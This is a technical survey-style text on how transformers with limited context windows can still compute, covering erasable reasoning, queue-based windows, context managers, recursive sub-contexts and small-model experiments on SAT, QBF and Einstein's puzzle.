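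In the two-variable example, the 34 generated tokens take 405 query–key comparisons per query head in each layer. Recomputing the six answers takes another 54, for a total of 459, compared with 731 for append-only chain-of-thought. In the worst case with ten variables and 20 clauses, append-only chain-of-thought needs about 473 million comparisons. Erasing reduces this to at most 3.1 million, including less than 0.2 million for recomputation.

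Recomputation takes this little compute because each answer is a single token. It takes more in Einstein's puzzle, where A can be a complete table. Yang and colleagues include recomputation in their formula for attention compute by adding a term for each reduction. This term grows with the length of A and the length of the context it joins.

### How to make the training traces

A model needs to see examples before it writes [CALL] and [RETURN] in useful places. Yang and colleagues produced these examples by running conventional programs. They used DPLL for 3-SAT, a recursive search like the one above for QBF, and, for Einstein's puzzle, a solver that alternates between applying clues and guessing. Each program printed its steps as it ran, writing [CALL] whenever it entered a subproblem, and [SEP], an answer and [RETURN] whenever it left one.

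Yang and colleagues call the printout, one long text with nothing erased, a scaffolded chain-of-thought. They cut it into the pieces the model would process during a real run. Each piece starts with the context left by the previous reduction and ends with the next [RETURN], except the last, which ends with the end-of-text token. The two-variable example gives seven pieces, of lengths 13, 12, 16, 18, 16, 12 and 6.

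Training on these pieces is ordinary next-token prediction, except that the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) covers only the tokens that are new in each piece. The seven pieces contain 93 tokens, but 58 of them are the prompt or text carried over from earlier rounds. Without this restriction, training would count a token again in every later piece that still contains it. Yang and colleagues store the position where the new tokens begin in each piece and compute the loss from there on, which covers 35 tokens across the seven pieces.

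During training, the model also predicts each new token from the same context it will have in use. For example, it learns to predict what follows "x=0 false" after the working that led to "false" has been erased. Append-only training on the same text would have the model predict the same tokens, but from the complete history each time.

A later section covers how accurately small models trained this way solve the problems.

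### Someone has to know the algorithm

This method of generating data works when someone can already write a program that solves the problem. The program fixes the order of the steps, where each subproblem begins and ends, and what its answer must contain. It can also produce as many examples as training needs. The model learns to carry out a known procedure in little memory, but the experiments don't test whether it could find a procedure or decide what is safe to forget on its own.

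Some kinds of reasoning have natural boundaries even without a program. Yang and colleagues give the example of Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, which uses the lemma that every whole number above 1 has a prime divisor. Once the lemma is proved, its proof can be erased. But a model has to write [CALL] before it starts a subproblem, and on an unfamiliar problem it may be unable to predict that it is about to prove a lemma. A failed attempt may also turn up something useful that a short answer such as "failed" would lose. The talk lists how to bring PENCIL into real language models as an open question.

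*Structured Thoughts For Improved Reasoning And Context Pruning* (2026) creates training data by converting existing reasoning datasets into structured traces, in which marked attempts lead to marked outcomes, without a solver or human labels. A first round of fine-tuning uses these traces, and a second uses attention masks to block the model's access to each attempt once it has written the outcome. This method doesn't require a known algorithm, but the boundaries depend on how well an automatic procedure can divide reasoning that wasn't written with erasure in mind.

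## Dropping the oldest tokens, and what a window of fixed size can compute

A PENCIL model has to learn where to put its markers and what each answer must contain. A simpler way to limit the context, which needs no such learning, is to keep a window of fixed size and drop the oldest token each time the model writes a new one.

A model can still do long computations when its oldest tokens are dropped. The oldest token may hold the only record of something the model still needs, but the model can copy that information into the new token just before the old one disappears. The window then works as a queue, with tokens leaving at the front and joining at the rear.

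### Counting in a window of four tokens

Suppose the window holds a three-digit binary number, lowest digit first, followed by an end marker, #. Each token also records a carry, which is 1 while the model still has to add one to the next digit. To write a new token, the model needs only the digit in the oldest token and the carry in the newest. The model copies the digit if the carry is 0 and flips it if the carry is 1. After a flip, the carry stays 1 only if the original digit was 1. When the oldest token is #, the model writes # again with a carry of 1, which starts the next addition.

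| Window, oldest token first | Oldest token | Carry in the newest token | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 1 0 # | 1 | 1 | 0, carry 1 |
| 1 0 # 0 | 1 | 1 | 0, carry 1 |
| 0 # 0 0 | 0 | 1 | 1, carry 0 |
| # 0 0 1 | # | 0 | #, carry 1 |
| 0 0 1 # | | | |

The window starts with the number three and, four tokens later, holds the number four.

The 20-cell counter from the section on memory costs fits in a window of 21 tokens this way. Each addition takes 21 tokens, so the full run takes about 22 million tokens, compared with 2.6 million for append-only chain-of-thought. But the model compares each new token with at most 21 keys, for a total of 462 million comparisons per query head instead of 3.4 trillion. At the rates given earlier for an 8-billion-parameter model, the queue version would need about a fifth of the total arithmetic, despite writing eight times as many tokens.

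### From a queue to a tape

The counter moves through its digits in only one direction. A Turing machine can also move backward, and a queue can imitate this, though it takes more steps.

A Post machine has a finite set of states and a queue. At each step it deletes the front symbol, appends a symbol at the rear and may change its state. It can simulate a Turing machine by storing the tape in the queue as a ring, with the cell under the head at the front.

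A move to the right takes one step. The machine deletes the old symbol and appends the new one, which brings the next cell to the front.

Moving left is harder, because the cell the machine needs is at the rear of the queue. Suppose the queue is *a b c d*, and the machine has to change *a* to *A* and move left, which on the ring means to *d*. It can delete *a*, append a placeholder, and then write each symbol one place late, appending *A* when it reads *b*, *b* when it reads *c*, and *c* when it reads *d*. The queue is now placeholder, *A*, *b*, *c*, and the machine's state holds *d*. The placeholder marks the cell where *d* belongs, so the head has in effect moved one cell to the left.

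This requires cycling through the whole queue, which takes about *s* steps if the tape has *s* cells. A computation of *t* steps therefore takes at most order *t* · *s* steps on a Post machine.

### A window of *s* tokens equals a memory of *s* cells

*Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) constructs a transformer with one layer and one attention head that runs a Post machine in its context window of *s* tokens. Each token records a symbol and the machine's state. The positional encoding gives a score of 2 to the token *s* − 1 places back, 1 to the current token and 0 to all others. With idealised attention, the head selects the token with the highest score, which holds the symbol at the front of the queue. The current token supplies the state, and the feed-forward network applies the rule table. If the prompt is shorter than *s*, the model first writes padding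 tokens until the window is full.

The symbol this transformer needs is always the same distance back, so it doesn't have to search its history as Merrill and Sabharwal's does. Li and Wang can therefore keep the number of parameters and the bits per parameter constant for inputs of every length. Only the positional encoding changes, because it has to mark the position *s* − 1 tokens back.

They write WINDOW[*s*(*n*)] for the class of problems that such a constant-size transformer can solve with a window of order *s*(*n*), however many tokens it writes. Their theorem is that for every non-decreasing *s*(*n*) ≥ *n*,

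WINDOW[*s*(*n*)] = SPACE[*s*(*n*)].

The construction above shows that the window is large enough. For the converse, a Turing machine can simulate the transformer by keeping the last *s* tokens on its tape. At each step, it computes the next token using extra space of order *s*, appends it, deletes the oldest token and clears its workspace.

A transformer of constant size with a window polynomial in *n* can thus solve exactly the problems in PSPACE, while an append-only model with a polynomial context can solve only problems in P. The condition *s*(*n*) ≥ *n* is needed because the window has to hold the whole input.

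### Several queues instead of one

The drawback is the number of tokens. Simulating a million machine steps in 1,000 cells could take a billion tokens, nearly all of them copies. For *t* steps in *s* cells, Li and Wang (2026), in *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers*, reduced the total from order *t* · *s* to order *t* · *s*ᶜ, where *c* can be any positive constant, while keeping the window at order *s*.

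They first split the tape at the head into two stacks, one for the cells on each side. Moving the head transfers a symbol from the top of one stack to the top of the other, so the machine only accesses the tops of the stacks.

Each stack is spread over several levels of queues that grow by a constant factor. With 1,000 cells and three levels, the levels have roughly 10, 100 and 1,000 cells, and the top of the stack is in the smallest. Adding or removing a symbol takes about one turn of that small queue, or 10 tokens. When the smallest level fills up, half of its contents move to the next level, and when it is empty, symbols move back. Each transfer takes a turn of the larger queue, so each level takes ten times as many tokens to reach as the one before, but it is used only about a tenth as often. Each level therefore adds an average of about 10 tokens per machine step, for a total of about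 30, ignoring constant factors.

By the same estimate, two levels would take about 63 tokens per step and seven would take about 19. More than seven levels don't help for a memory of this size, because the queues can hardly shrink further and each level adds tokens to every step.

All the queues share one context. Each token contains one cell from every queue, and each attention head reads the front of one queue, at a fixed distance back, so more queues require more heads or more layers. For a machine with one tape and three levels, the number of heads per layer times the number of layers has to be 18, because each of the two stacks uses three queues at every level. Two of the three queues hold the contents, and the third is a buffer. The construction needs the buffers because every queue has to delete and append exactly one cell per token, so it can't pause one queue while another advances.

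Because each head reads a single token at a fixed distance, the attention work per token doesn't grow with the window. Li and Wang see this as theoretical support for sparse attention in which each token attends only to the tokens 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on places back.

They leave open whether the overhead can shrink to a constant number of tokens per machine step. Another difficulty is that the positional encoding must contain the right distances from the start, which requires knowing in advance how much memory the computation will need. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) gives a looped version of the construction with several queues, which shortens both the window and the trace by packing several steps of the queue machine into each token.

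### Why summaries need fewer tokens

A model that summarises can use the same order of memory and write only a constant number of tokens per machine step. It writes one token for each of *s* steps, then a summary of about *s* tokens that records the tape contents, the state and the head's position, and starts again from the summary. This averages about two tokens per machine step, and the context never grows much beyond 3*s*.

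The saving comes from attention, which lets the model look up any cell directly between two summaries, while in the queue it has to wait until the cell comes round. But looking up a cell requires telling many positions apart, so Brösamle and Eckstein's network has to grow logarithmically. PENCIL also needs only order *t* tokens, but Li and Wang point out that its transformer, too, needs more bits for longer inputs.

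| Scheme | Context | Trace length | Tokens for a million steps in 1,000 cells | What grows in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Append-only | order *n* + *t* | order *t* | 1 million | precision, logarithmically |
| One queue | order *s* | order *t* · *s* | up to 1 billion | only the positional encoding |
| Queues on three levels | order *s* | order *t* · *s*^(1/3) | about 30 million | only the positional encoding |
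| Summaries | order *s* | order *t* | about 2 million | depth and width, logarithmically |

The token counts ignore constant factors, except that the summary row counts one summary token per step. The append-only row is for Merrill and Sabharwal's construction.

In practice, a logarithmic increase in the size of the network is usually worth accepting to avoid using 1,000 times as many tokens. The queue construction is more interesting as a result about memory, because it shows that the extra power does not come from a model that gets bigger with its input.

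### The window that doesn't grow

In all these results, the window grows with the input, but a deployed model's window has some fixed length *N*. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, argue that this makes it misleading to call transformers Turing-complete, meaning able to compute everything a Turing machine can. A Turing machine is a single device that accepts inputs of any length, while a proof that lets the window or the precision grow describes a family of models, one for each input length. Cui et al. compare this to circuits, which also differ for each input length.

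They classify 14 published constructions by their assumptions. In all 14, the window grows with the input, the running time or the memory, and only two, including the single-queue construction, keep the precision constant.

To describe a deployed model, Cui and colleagues define a fixed system with three parts:

- a transformer with fixed weights, fixed precision and a window of *N* tokens, which turns the contents of its window into probabilities for the next token
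- a deterministic decoding rule, which picks a token from those probabilities
- a context manager, which stores text outside the model, chooses what goes into the window at each step, and updates the stored text with the new token

The question is interesting only if the context manager is simple, because a manager that could run arbitrary programs could do the whole computation itself. The manager therefore has only a constant amount of working memory besides its stored text, and it can make only small changes to that text, such as removing the first token or adding one at the end.

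### Summaries inside a fixed window

When the input is longer than the window, a summarising context manager feeds it in until the window is nearly full. The model then replaces the contents with a short summary, and the manager feeds the next part of the input into the freed space. The summary can be several tokens long, but it must always fit in the window.

Cui and colleagues prove that such a system can do no more than a Turing machine with constant memory. It stores what it has kept from the text read so far in at most *N* tokens, and a finite vocabulary allows only finitely many sequences of that length. The system is therefore a finite-state machine that reads its input once from left to right, and the problems such machines can solve are called regular languages.

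A simple problem outside this class is checking whether the input has the form *x*#*x*, the same string twice with a marker in between. If the strings are long enough, there are more possible strings than possible window contents, so two different strings, *x* and *y*, must leave the window with the same contents when the system reaches the marker. The system then gives the same answer to *x*#*x* and *y*#*x*, and one of the answers is wrong. Similar arguments rule out recognising palindromes and checking binary additions.

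The theorem holds for every fixed *N*, but for a large window it guarantees failure only on very long inputs. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and a window of 131,072, the number of possible contents has about 670,000 digits, so the counting argument applies only once *x* is longer than about 2.2 million bits. A real model would probably fail on much shorter inputs because of its own limits rather than the window's, since reaching that length would require it to pack the bits perfectly into its summary.

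This is consistent with Brösamle and Eckstein's theorem that summaries can match a Turing machine's memory, because their context is long enough to hold a summary of the whole tape.

### Appending to a queue outside the window

A different context manager keeps the whole text in a queue outside the model. At each step it shows the model the first *N* tokens, deletes the first one, and appends the model's output to the end of the queue. This placement is unusual for a language model, which is trained to predict the token right after the text in its window.

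The queue loses one token and gains one at every step, so its length never changes. Cui and colleagues show that the model can therefore compute exactly what a Turing machine can compute with memory proportional to the length of the input. Such a machine can store the queue and simulate the model. Conversely, a window of only two tokens is enough to simulate the machine. For any rule that assigns one output token to each pair of tokens, Cui and colleagues construct a one-layer transformer with ordinary softmax attention that follows the rule.

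*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) supplies the rest of that argument by showing how two-token rules can simulate a tape. Its system is much slower than a Post machine. The model reads the two oldest tokens but not the newest, so it has no state to carry along. It rewrites each symbol based only on that symbol and its right-hand neighbour.

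A marker for the head's position can easily move left, because a symbol with the marker on its right can take it over. Moving it right requires a signal to travel left around the whole ring. No cell can count how far the signal has gone, so the construction uses signals that circulate at different speeds. In a queue of 100 symbols, simulating a step to the left takes 200 iterations and a step to the right takes 980,400.

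### Two tokens at a time

A system that always appends one token can't get more memory than it started with, so it can't simulate every Turing machine. Schuurmans and colleagues remove this limit by letting the model append either one token or two, which is enough for Turing completeness. When the simulated head reaches the end marker, the model writes a blank cell followed by a new end marker, making the tape one cell longer.

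The researchers tested this on an existing model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They used one of the smallest known universal Turing machines, which can simulate any other Turing machine and has 15 states and two symbols. Its translation into queue rules has 2,027 rules over 262 symbols, and only 16 of the rules produce two symbols. They put all the rules in the model's prompt, turned off random sampling, and checked each rule. The model got every one right. Since the computation consists only of these rules, the model can in principle run any program this way, given an unlimited queue.

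Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, reduced the list to 1,857 rules and got a Llama 4 model to follow all of them. They also got randomly initialised networks to follow every rule. They kept these networks frozen and trained only a code that translates the rules' symbols into inputs for the network and its outputs back into symbols. This worked for networks above a certain size, which depended on the architecture.

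Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training makes it possible to use ordinary language to call on a model's ability to perform any computation, but doesn't create that ability. For their result, the network only has to work as a lookup table with fewer than 2,000 entries, and the queue outside it holds everything the computation has to remember. Turing completeness in this sense is therefore almost no guide to how well a model reasons.

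### A memory to read and write

*Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) describes an earlier system with a memory that the model can address directly. The memory is a dictionary that stores each cell of the simulated tape as a named entry. At every step, a small program fetches the next prompt from the dictionary and inserts the symbol under the head. The model, Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B, answers with the symbol to write, the direction to move and the name of the next prompt, and the program updates the dictionary.

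Schuurmans used the same 15-state machine, so the model had to get at most 30 combinations of state and symbol right. The memory can grow without limit, and the model doesn't have to copy the tape repeatedly to reach a cell. But the outside program does more, including tracking the head's position. Schuurmans and colleagues later described the reliance on outside programs as a weakness of this result, and their queue was meant to avoid it.

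Cui and colleagues put the results side by side:

| Context manager | Where the memory is | What a fixed model can compute |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | in the window, *N* tokens | at most what a constant-space machine can, so only regular languages |
| Queue, one token appended per step | outside, as long as the input | exactly what a linear-space machine can |
| Queue, one or two tokens appended per step | outside, without limit | everything a Turing machine can |
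| Memory to read and write | outside, without limit | everything a Turing machine can |

### Where the memory has to be

Li and Wang's theorem gives the window size that a computation needs if the window is its only memory, while the table shows what one unchanging model can do with inputs of every length, depending on the system around it. Both results follow from counting the available memory. If the window in the theorem stayed at *N* tokens, the Turing machine that simulates the transformer would also need only constant memory. The appending context manager is essentially the same queue, stored outside the window instead of inside it.

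A computation that needs *s* cells requires storage of order *s*, however the context is managed. Cui and colleagues are right that a growing window doesn't make a single deployed model Turing-complete. But by their standard, a laptop without external storage can also recognise only regular languages, and people still find it useful to ask how much memory a program needs on it. For inputs up to some maximum length, the window theorem gives the corresponding memory requirement for a transformer.

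The objection matters most once a task no longer fits in the window. Cui and colleagues note that coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI have commands that replace earlier context with a summary. These assistants can also save files and run programs, which gives them memory outside the window. Without those abilities, they would belong in the first row of the table.

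## Solving subproblems in separate contexts

A system can also gain memory beyond the context window by storing the model's unfinished work. In the recursive models of Yang and colleagues, the model solves each subproblem in a new context while the system stores the text the model was working on.

The model has one pair of markers for calls and another for returns. When it writes a subproblem between call markers, a simple program cuts that text out of the current context, pauses that context, and starts the same model on a new one that holds only the subproblem. When the model writes an answer between return markers, the program discards the current context and appends the answer to the paused one. The model can make further calls from a new context, so paused contexts form a stack. A return from the outermost context ends the run.

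For example, the model could work out (2 + 3) × 4 − 1 like this:

| Context | Starts with | Calls | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| outermost | (2 + 3) × 4 − 1 | (2 + 3) × 4 | 19 |
| second | (2 + 3) × 4 | 2 + 3 | 20 |
| third | 2 + 3 | nothing | 5 |

While the model adds 2 and 3, its context doesn't contain the multiplication or the subtraction, both of which PENCIL would keep. A recursive model therefore has to write everything the subproblem needs into the call.

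Under the basic rule, the parent context keeps the answer but not the question. Yang and colleagues also define two variants. One puts the original problem at the start of every context, and the other leaves a copy of each subproblem in the parent.

### Active context and total stack

The active context is the one the model is reading, and it has to fit in the context window. The total stack is the active context plus all the paused ones. Yang and colleagues measure the first as local space and the second as global space.

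For example, PENCIL needed a peak context of 274 tokens for the 30-variable, 60-clause formula from the section on PENCIL. If a recursive model sees the formula at the start of every context, and each call lists the values chosen so far, the active context peaks at 183 tokens by the same count, when the model checks the clauses. But the total stack reaches about 650 tokens, even if the program stores the formula only once, because each context repeats the values chosen in the contexts above it.

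The saving is larger when the parent contexts are long. In the Go experiments, covered in a later section, the longest active context was 54 tokens, compared with 595 for PENCIL.

A system can store paused contexts as text or as KV cache entries. For the 8-billion-parameter model from the section on memory costs, 100 paused contexts of 1,000 tokens each would take up 13 GB as cache entries and less than a megabyte as text. However, the model has to process stored text again each time it returns to a context. With either method, attention covers only the active context, so it takes far less computation than it would over the whole stack.

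### A fixed number of levels

If the number of nested contexts can't grow with the input, a recursive model with an active context of order *S* can solve exactly the problems in SPACE(*S*). Yang and colleagues prove that two contexts are enough. The inner one simulates a Turing machine, writing one token per step. Once it has written about twice as many tokens as a summary needs, it returns an opening call marker followed by a summary of the machine's tape, state and head position. The program appends this to the outer context, where the model only has to add the closing marker to complete the call. A new inner context then starts from the summary.

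This is summarised chain-of-thought carried out with calls and returns. It takes about 1.5 tokens per machine step. The inner context peaks at about four times the length of a summary, when it holds the old summary, the steps taken since it and the new summary.

More levels don't help as long as their number is fixed. A Turing machine can simulate the model by storing the whole stack on its tape. With *D* contexts of *S* tokens each, this takes order *D* · *S* cells, which is order *S* if *D* is constant. A scheme with a single context is the case *D* = 1, so no rule for summarising or deleting text can take it beyond SPACE(*S*). The queue systems in the previous section can use more space than their windows hold because they keep text elsewhere, but that text also counts as space in this argument.

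By the same calculation, if both the depth and the active context are polynomial in the input length, the total stack is too, and the model can solve only problems in PSPACE. Solving problems outside PSPACE requires a stack that grows faster than any polynomial.

Walter Savitch's 1970 theorem is a good example of recursion at moderate depth. It concerns nondeterministic machines, which may have several possible moves at each step. To find out whether such a machine can get from one configuration to another in 1,024 steps, a program tries every halfway configuration. For each one, it checks whether the machine can reach it in 512 steps and then reach the target in another 512. It splits each of these checks in the same way. If the machine uses *S* cells, the recursion has order *S* levels and each level stores a few configurations, so the program needs order *S*² memory. A recursive model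 could follow this procedure with an active context of order *S*.

In *Recursive turing machines*, Savitch (1977) later added recursive calls to the Turing machine and studied the time and storage needed to run recursive algorithms without such calls. Yang and colleagues see this work as the closest precedent for their model.

### Unlimited depth

With no limit on depth, an active context of order *S* is enough to solve any problem that a Turing machine can solve in 2^(O(*S*)) time, provided *S* is at least the input length.

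| Nesting of contexts | What an active context of order *S* can solve | If *S* is polynomial in the input length |
|---|---|---|
| no calls | everything that takes time of order *S*, and nothing that needs much more than *S*² | P |
| a fixed number of levels | SPACE(*S*) | PSPACE |
| unlimited | TIME(2^O(*S*)), or exponential time in *S* | EXPTIME |

Unlimited recursion is provably more powerful than append-only chain-of-thought, because P and EXPTIME are known to differ. Its advantage over summaries depends on the conjecture that PSPACE and EXPTIME differ. Yang and colleagues say in their abstract that recursion strictly surpasses single-context schemes, but for polynomial contexts this is only widely believed.

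The proof never writes down the machine's whole tape. It has the model answer questions such as "What symbol is in cell *p* after *t* steps?" in these stages:

1. If *t* is 0, read the answer from the input, or return a blank if the cell lies outside it.
2. Otherwise, make a call to find out where the head was after *t* − 1 steps.
3. If the head was on another cell, step *t* didn't change cell *p*. Ask what cell *p* held after *t* − 1 steps, and return that answer.
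4. If the head was on cell *p*, ask for the machine's state and the symbol under the head after *t* − 1 steps. Look up the machine's rule for that combination and return the symbol it writes.

Similar procedures find the state and the head's position. Each context holds the input, a few short answers, and the numbers *t* and *p* in binary. For a million steps, each number takes about 20 digits. The active context is therefore short even if the machine has filled 100,000 cells, whereas a summary would have to list them all.

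Yang and colleagues give a second proof, based on alternation. In some states, an alternating machine accepts if at least one possible next move leads to acceptance; in others, every move must. Evaluating it is like analysing a two-player game, where a position is won if some move wins against every reply. Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer proved in 1981 that alternating machines with memory of order *S* solve exactly the problems that ordinary machines solve in time exponential in *S*.

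A recursive model can evaluate such a machine with one configuration per context. It makes a call for each of the two possible next configurations and combines the yes-or-no answers with "or" or "and". The QBF search works the same way, but its depth is only the number of variables. An alternating machine can run for exponentially many steps, and the stack can grow to hold one context for each step.

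### What unlimited depth costs

In the cell-by-cell proof, a question about step *t* leads to questions about step *t* − 1, and so on back to the start. For a million steps, the stack holds at least a million contexts at its deepest. Even if each paused context has only a few dozen tokens besides the input, the stack has tens of millions. The model attends to much less text, but the system stores far more than the 100,000 cells the machine used.

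The trace is also enormous, because contexts can't share their answers. If two contexts both need the head's position after step 500, each has to compute it separately. Yang and colleagues bound the number of calls for a computation of t steps by order 4ᵗ, which is about a million for ten steps and a number with about 600,000 digits for a million steps.

The usual remedy is memoisation, which stores each answer the first time it is computed and looks it up after that. This reduces the number of calls to exponential in *S*, in line with the original running time, but memoisation isn't part of the basic model. It also needs external storage with entries for every step of the computation, the kind of history that append-only chain-of-thought keeps in its context.

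The active context must still hold any input that a call reads. Yang and colleagues put the context's length at *n* plus order log *t* for an input of *n* tokens and a computation of *t* steps.

The theorem shows that a small active context doesn't limit which problems a model can solve if the model has enough time and storage elsewhere, but it doesn't provide a practical way to run arbitrary computations. Recursion is practical when a problem splits into subproblems with short descriptions and short answers, and the nesting isn't too deep.

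### Richer controllers

The program that handles calls and returns in a recursive model is very simple. Real agent systems, in which models use tools and work through many steps, often have more elaborate controllers. These may rewrite prompts, use several models or start other controllers.

Yang and colleagues discuss an example with a prover and a verifier. The prover writes a proof, and the verifier judges it correct, wrong or incomplete. If the proof is incomplete, the verifier lists the missing subgoals and starts the prover again on each one.

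Yang and colleagues prove that such controllers add no power beyond that of recursive models. If each call stores at most *L* symbols, the whole system can solve only problems solvable in time exponential in *L*. There are only exponentially many texts of length *L* or less, so a Turing machine can make a table with a row for every possible input to every controller. The table starts blank, and the machine goes through it repeatedly, running each controller and looking up the results of any calls. Each entry changes at most once, from blank to an answer, so the table is finished after exponentially many passes. With a fixed number of levels, the limit is again SPACE(*L*).

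The tools must run within exponential time and order *L* memory. They must always give the same output for the same input, so a file system that the agent can write to and read from later doesn't qualify. If the controller keeps the files, they count towards *L*. The optimality result therefore applies only to systems whose only large memory is the stack of paused calls. An agent with unlimited files can exceed this optimum, as can the systems in the previous section that use external queues and dictionaries.

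### Errors in a subproblem

The theorems assume that every call returns the right answer. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a mistake in a subproblem can spread to the final result, and that this risk grows as the recursion gets deeper. But they argue that the same can happen in an equally long append-only chain, and that a return at least deletes the faulty reasoning, so it can't cause errors in the parent or later subproblems.

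Returning only a subproblem's answer keeps harmless false starts out of the parent's context. But if the answer is wrong, the parent receives it without the working that might have revealed the mistake. If a result depends on 1,000 calls and each is right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, all are right only about 37% of the time. A model could check important answers by solving their subproblems again, though this would make the trace longer.

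### Learning from less text

Separate contexts can also affect what a model learns. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared small transformers trained on the same recursive calculations. One kind was given the full trace, and the other was given only the active context.

In theory, a model that sees the full trace can do everything that a model that sees only the active context can. The proof adds a constant number of layers to pick out the active context, and the number of parameters grows only by a constant factor. When the test problems resembled the training problems, both kinds of model reached nearly perfect accuracy with enough data.

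The models differed on longer problems. After training on traces of up to 595 tokens, they had to solve problems with traces 1.5 to 2 times that long. The recursive model answered 99.6% correctly and the append-only model 14.2%. The answers were single digits, so guessing would give about 10%. On traces more than five times the training limit, where some of the individual contexts were also longer than in training, the recursive model's accuracy fell to 76.4%.

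One reason is that the full trace contains misleading patterns. In one experiment, a value returned by a deeply nested call always matched the final answer during training but not in the test. The append-only model gave that value as its answer 92.7% of the time and was right 7.0% of the time. The recursive model did not have the value in its context when it produced the final answer, and was right 87.3% of the time.

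### Context folding

Most existing systems use only a few levels. *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives an agent one tool to open a branch for a subtask and another to return from it with a short report. The system then removes the steps taken inside the branch. The agent can't open a branch within a branch, so there are never more than two levels.

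A branch starts with the main thread in its context, which makes context folding closer to PENCIL than to a recursive model. This also means that returning from a branch takes little compute, because the system can roll the cache back to its state before the branch and append the report.

Sun and colleagues trained a 36-billion-parameter model to work this way with a context of 32,768 tokens and up to 10 branches. It answered 62.0% of questions on BrowseComp-Plus, a document-search test, compared with 54.0% for the same model trained to work in a single context ten times as long. Some of the gain came from extra reward terms in training, such as penalties for filling the main thread with work that belonged in branches. When trained with the same reinforcement learning method as the long-context model, folding scored 56.7% and an agent that summarised scored 52.7%.

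### Recursive Language Models

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) addresses long inputs. The system stores the user's prompt as a variable in a Python session and gives the model only basic facts about it, such as its length and how it begins. The model writes code to search the prompt or split it up, and the code can call language models on the pieces, thousands of times in a loop if necessary.

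Zhang and colleagues number the depths from 0, where the code can't call a model. At depth 1 it can call ordinary language models, and at greater depths the models it calls can have their own Python sessions. The table gives scores for two 2025 models on OOLONG, which requires classifying and counting almost every entry in a long list, and OOLONG-Pairs, which requires comparing pairs of entries.

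| Setup | GPT-5, OOLONG | GPT-5, OOLONG-Pairs | Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| model alone | 44.0 | 0.1 | 36.0 | 0.1 |
| depth 0 | 36.0 | 43.9 | 43.5 | 17.3 |
| depth 1 | 56.0 | 58.0 | 48.0 | 23.1 |
| depth 2 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 26.0 | 19.0 |
| depth 3 | 58.0 | 76.0 | 32.0 | 21.1 |

Greater depth helped GPT-5, mainly on pairs, but Qwen3-Coder did best on both tests at depth 1. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to Qwen3-Coder's frequent syntax errors, which also occur in the calls that write their own code.

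Yang and colleagues classify both context folding and Recursive Language Models as shallow recursion, with no more power than summaries. This classification fits context folding but is less informative about Recursive Language Models, because their Python sessions can store the prompt and intermediate results outside every context. Even at depth 0, the code can carry out long computations on this stored data, so the power of these models depends on the size of the storage as well as the recursion depth.

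In *Think, But Don't Overthink*, Wang (2026) repeated some of the experiments with other models. DeepSeek v3.2 scored 0.0% on OOLONG without recursion, 42.1% at depth 1 and 33.7% at depth 2. Without recursion, it also solved a simple search task perfectly in 3.6 seconds. At depth 2, the same task took 344.5 seconds and accuracy fell to 70%. In Wang's logs, models confused code with final answers and repeatedly checked results they already had.

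The slowdown is clear, but the OOLONG scores are weak evidence about the effect of depth. Each comes from a single run on 20 problems, so the drop from depth 1 to depth 2 amounts to fewer than two problems. The score of zero is also misleading, because Wang found that the model had worked out the answers but hadn't given them in the required format.

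## Small models trained to erase their steps

Researchers have trained small transformers on logic problems, puzzles and a board game to test whether models can learn to erase their steps as the theorems allow. In each experiment, a conventional program solves the problems and prints its steps, and the model learns to reproduce them. Researchers can then isolate the effect of erasing by training one model to keep all the steps and another to learn the same steps with erasing.

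### PENCIL in a window of 2,048 tokens

Yang and colleagues trained a 6-layer transformer with 10.6 million parameters on 3-SAT and QBF, and an 8-layer one with 25.2 million parameters on Einstein's puzzle. Both had a 2,048-token window. The append-only models had the same architecture, batch size and learning rate. Their traces kept PENCIL's markers, in case the extra structure made the task easier to learn. A third kind of model answered without writing any steps.

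The table gives the percentage of 100 new formulas that each model judged correctly. True and false formulas were equally common, so guessing would give about 50%.

| Variables | SAT, no steps | SAT, append-only | SAT, PENCIL | QBF, no steps | QBF, append-only | QBF, PENCIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 57 | 100 | 100 | 82 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | 51 | 99 | 99 | 68 | 94 | 100 |
| 7 | 46 | 84 | 99 | 60 | 74 | 100 |
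| 8 | 51 | 63 | 100 | 69 | 72 | 100 |
| 10 | 51 | 50 | 100 | 66 | 73 | 100 |

PENCIL stays at 99% or above throughout. The append-only model gets much worse beyond six variables, and with ten it does no better on SAT than the model that writes no steps. On QBF, even the model without steps beats guessing, so it must have learned some shortcut.

The append-only model's score on QBF with ten variables is 61% in the paper's text but 73% in its table. Neither figure differs clearly from the 66% scored by the model without steps, because a score on 100 formulas has a standard error of about five points.

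On Einstein's puzzle with three houses, both PENCIL and the append-only model were right 99% of the time. With four houses, PENCIL scored 100% and the append-only model 34%. With five, the scores were 97% and 25%, and guessing would give 20%. PENCIL took 43 seconds on average to solve a five-house puzzle.

### How much of the gap is lack of room

Yang and colleagues truncated every sequence that was too long for the window, under every method. The longest ten-variable QBF trace had 151,661 tokens, so an append-only model's window could hold little more than 1% of it. Truncating such a trace removes either the formula at the start or the answer at the end.

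If each variable roughly doubles the trace, the longest QBF traces exceed the 2,048-token window at about four or five variables. Many traces are much shorter because the search stops as soon as it has an answer, which may be why accuracy doesn't drop much until six variables. The window limit therefore causes much of the append-only model's failure on larger problems. On the smallest formulas and the three-house puzzle, the two methods are about equally accurate.

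Some of PENCIL's contexts were also too long to fit. The longest had 2,507 tokens on SAT and 3,335 on Einstein's puzzle. Its high accuracy suggests that few problems came near these lengths, or that the missing text rarely mattered.

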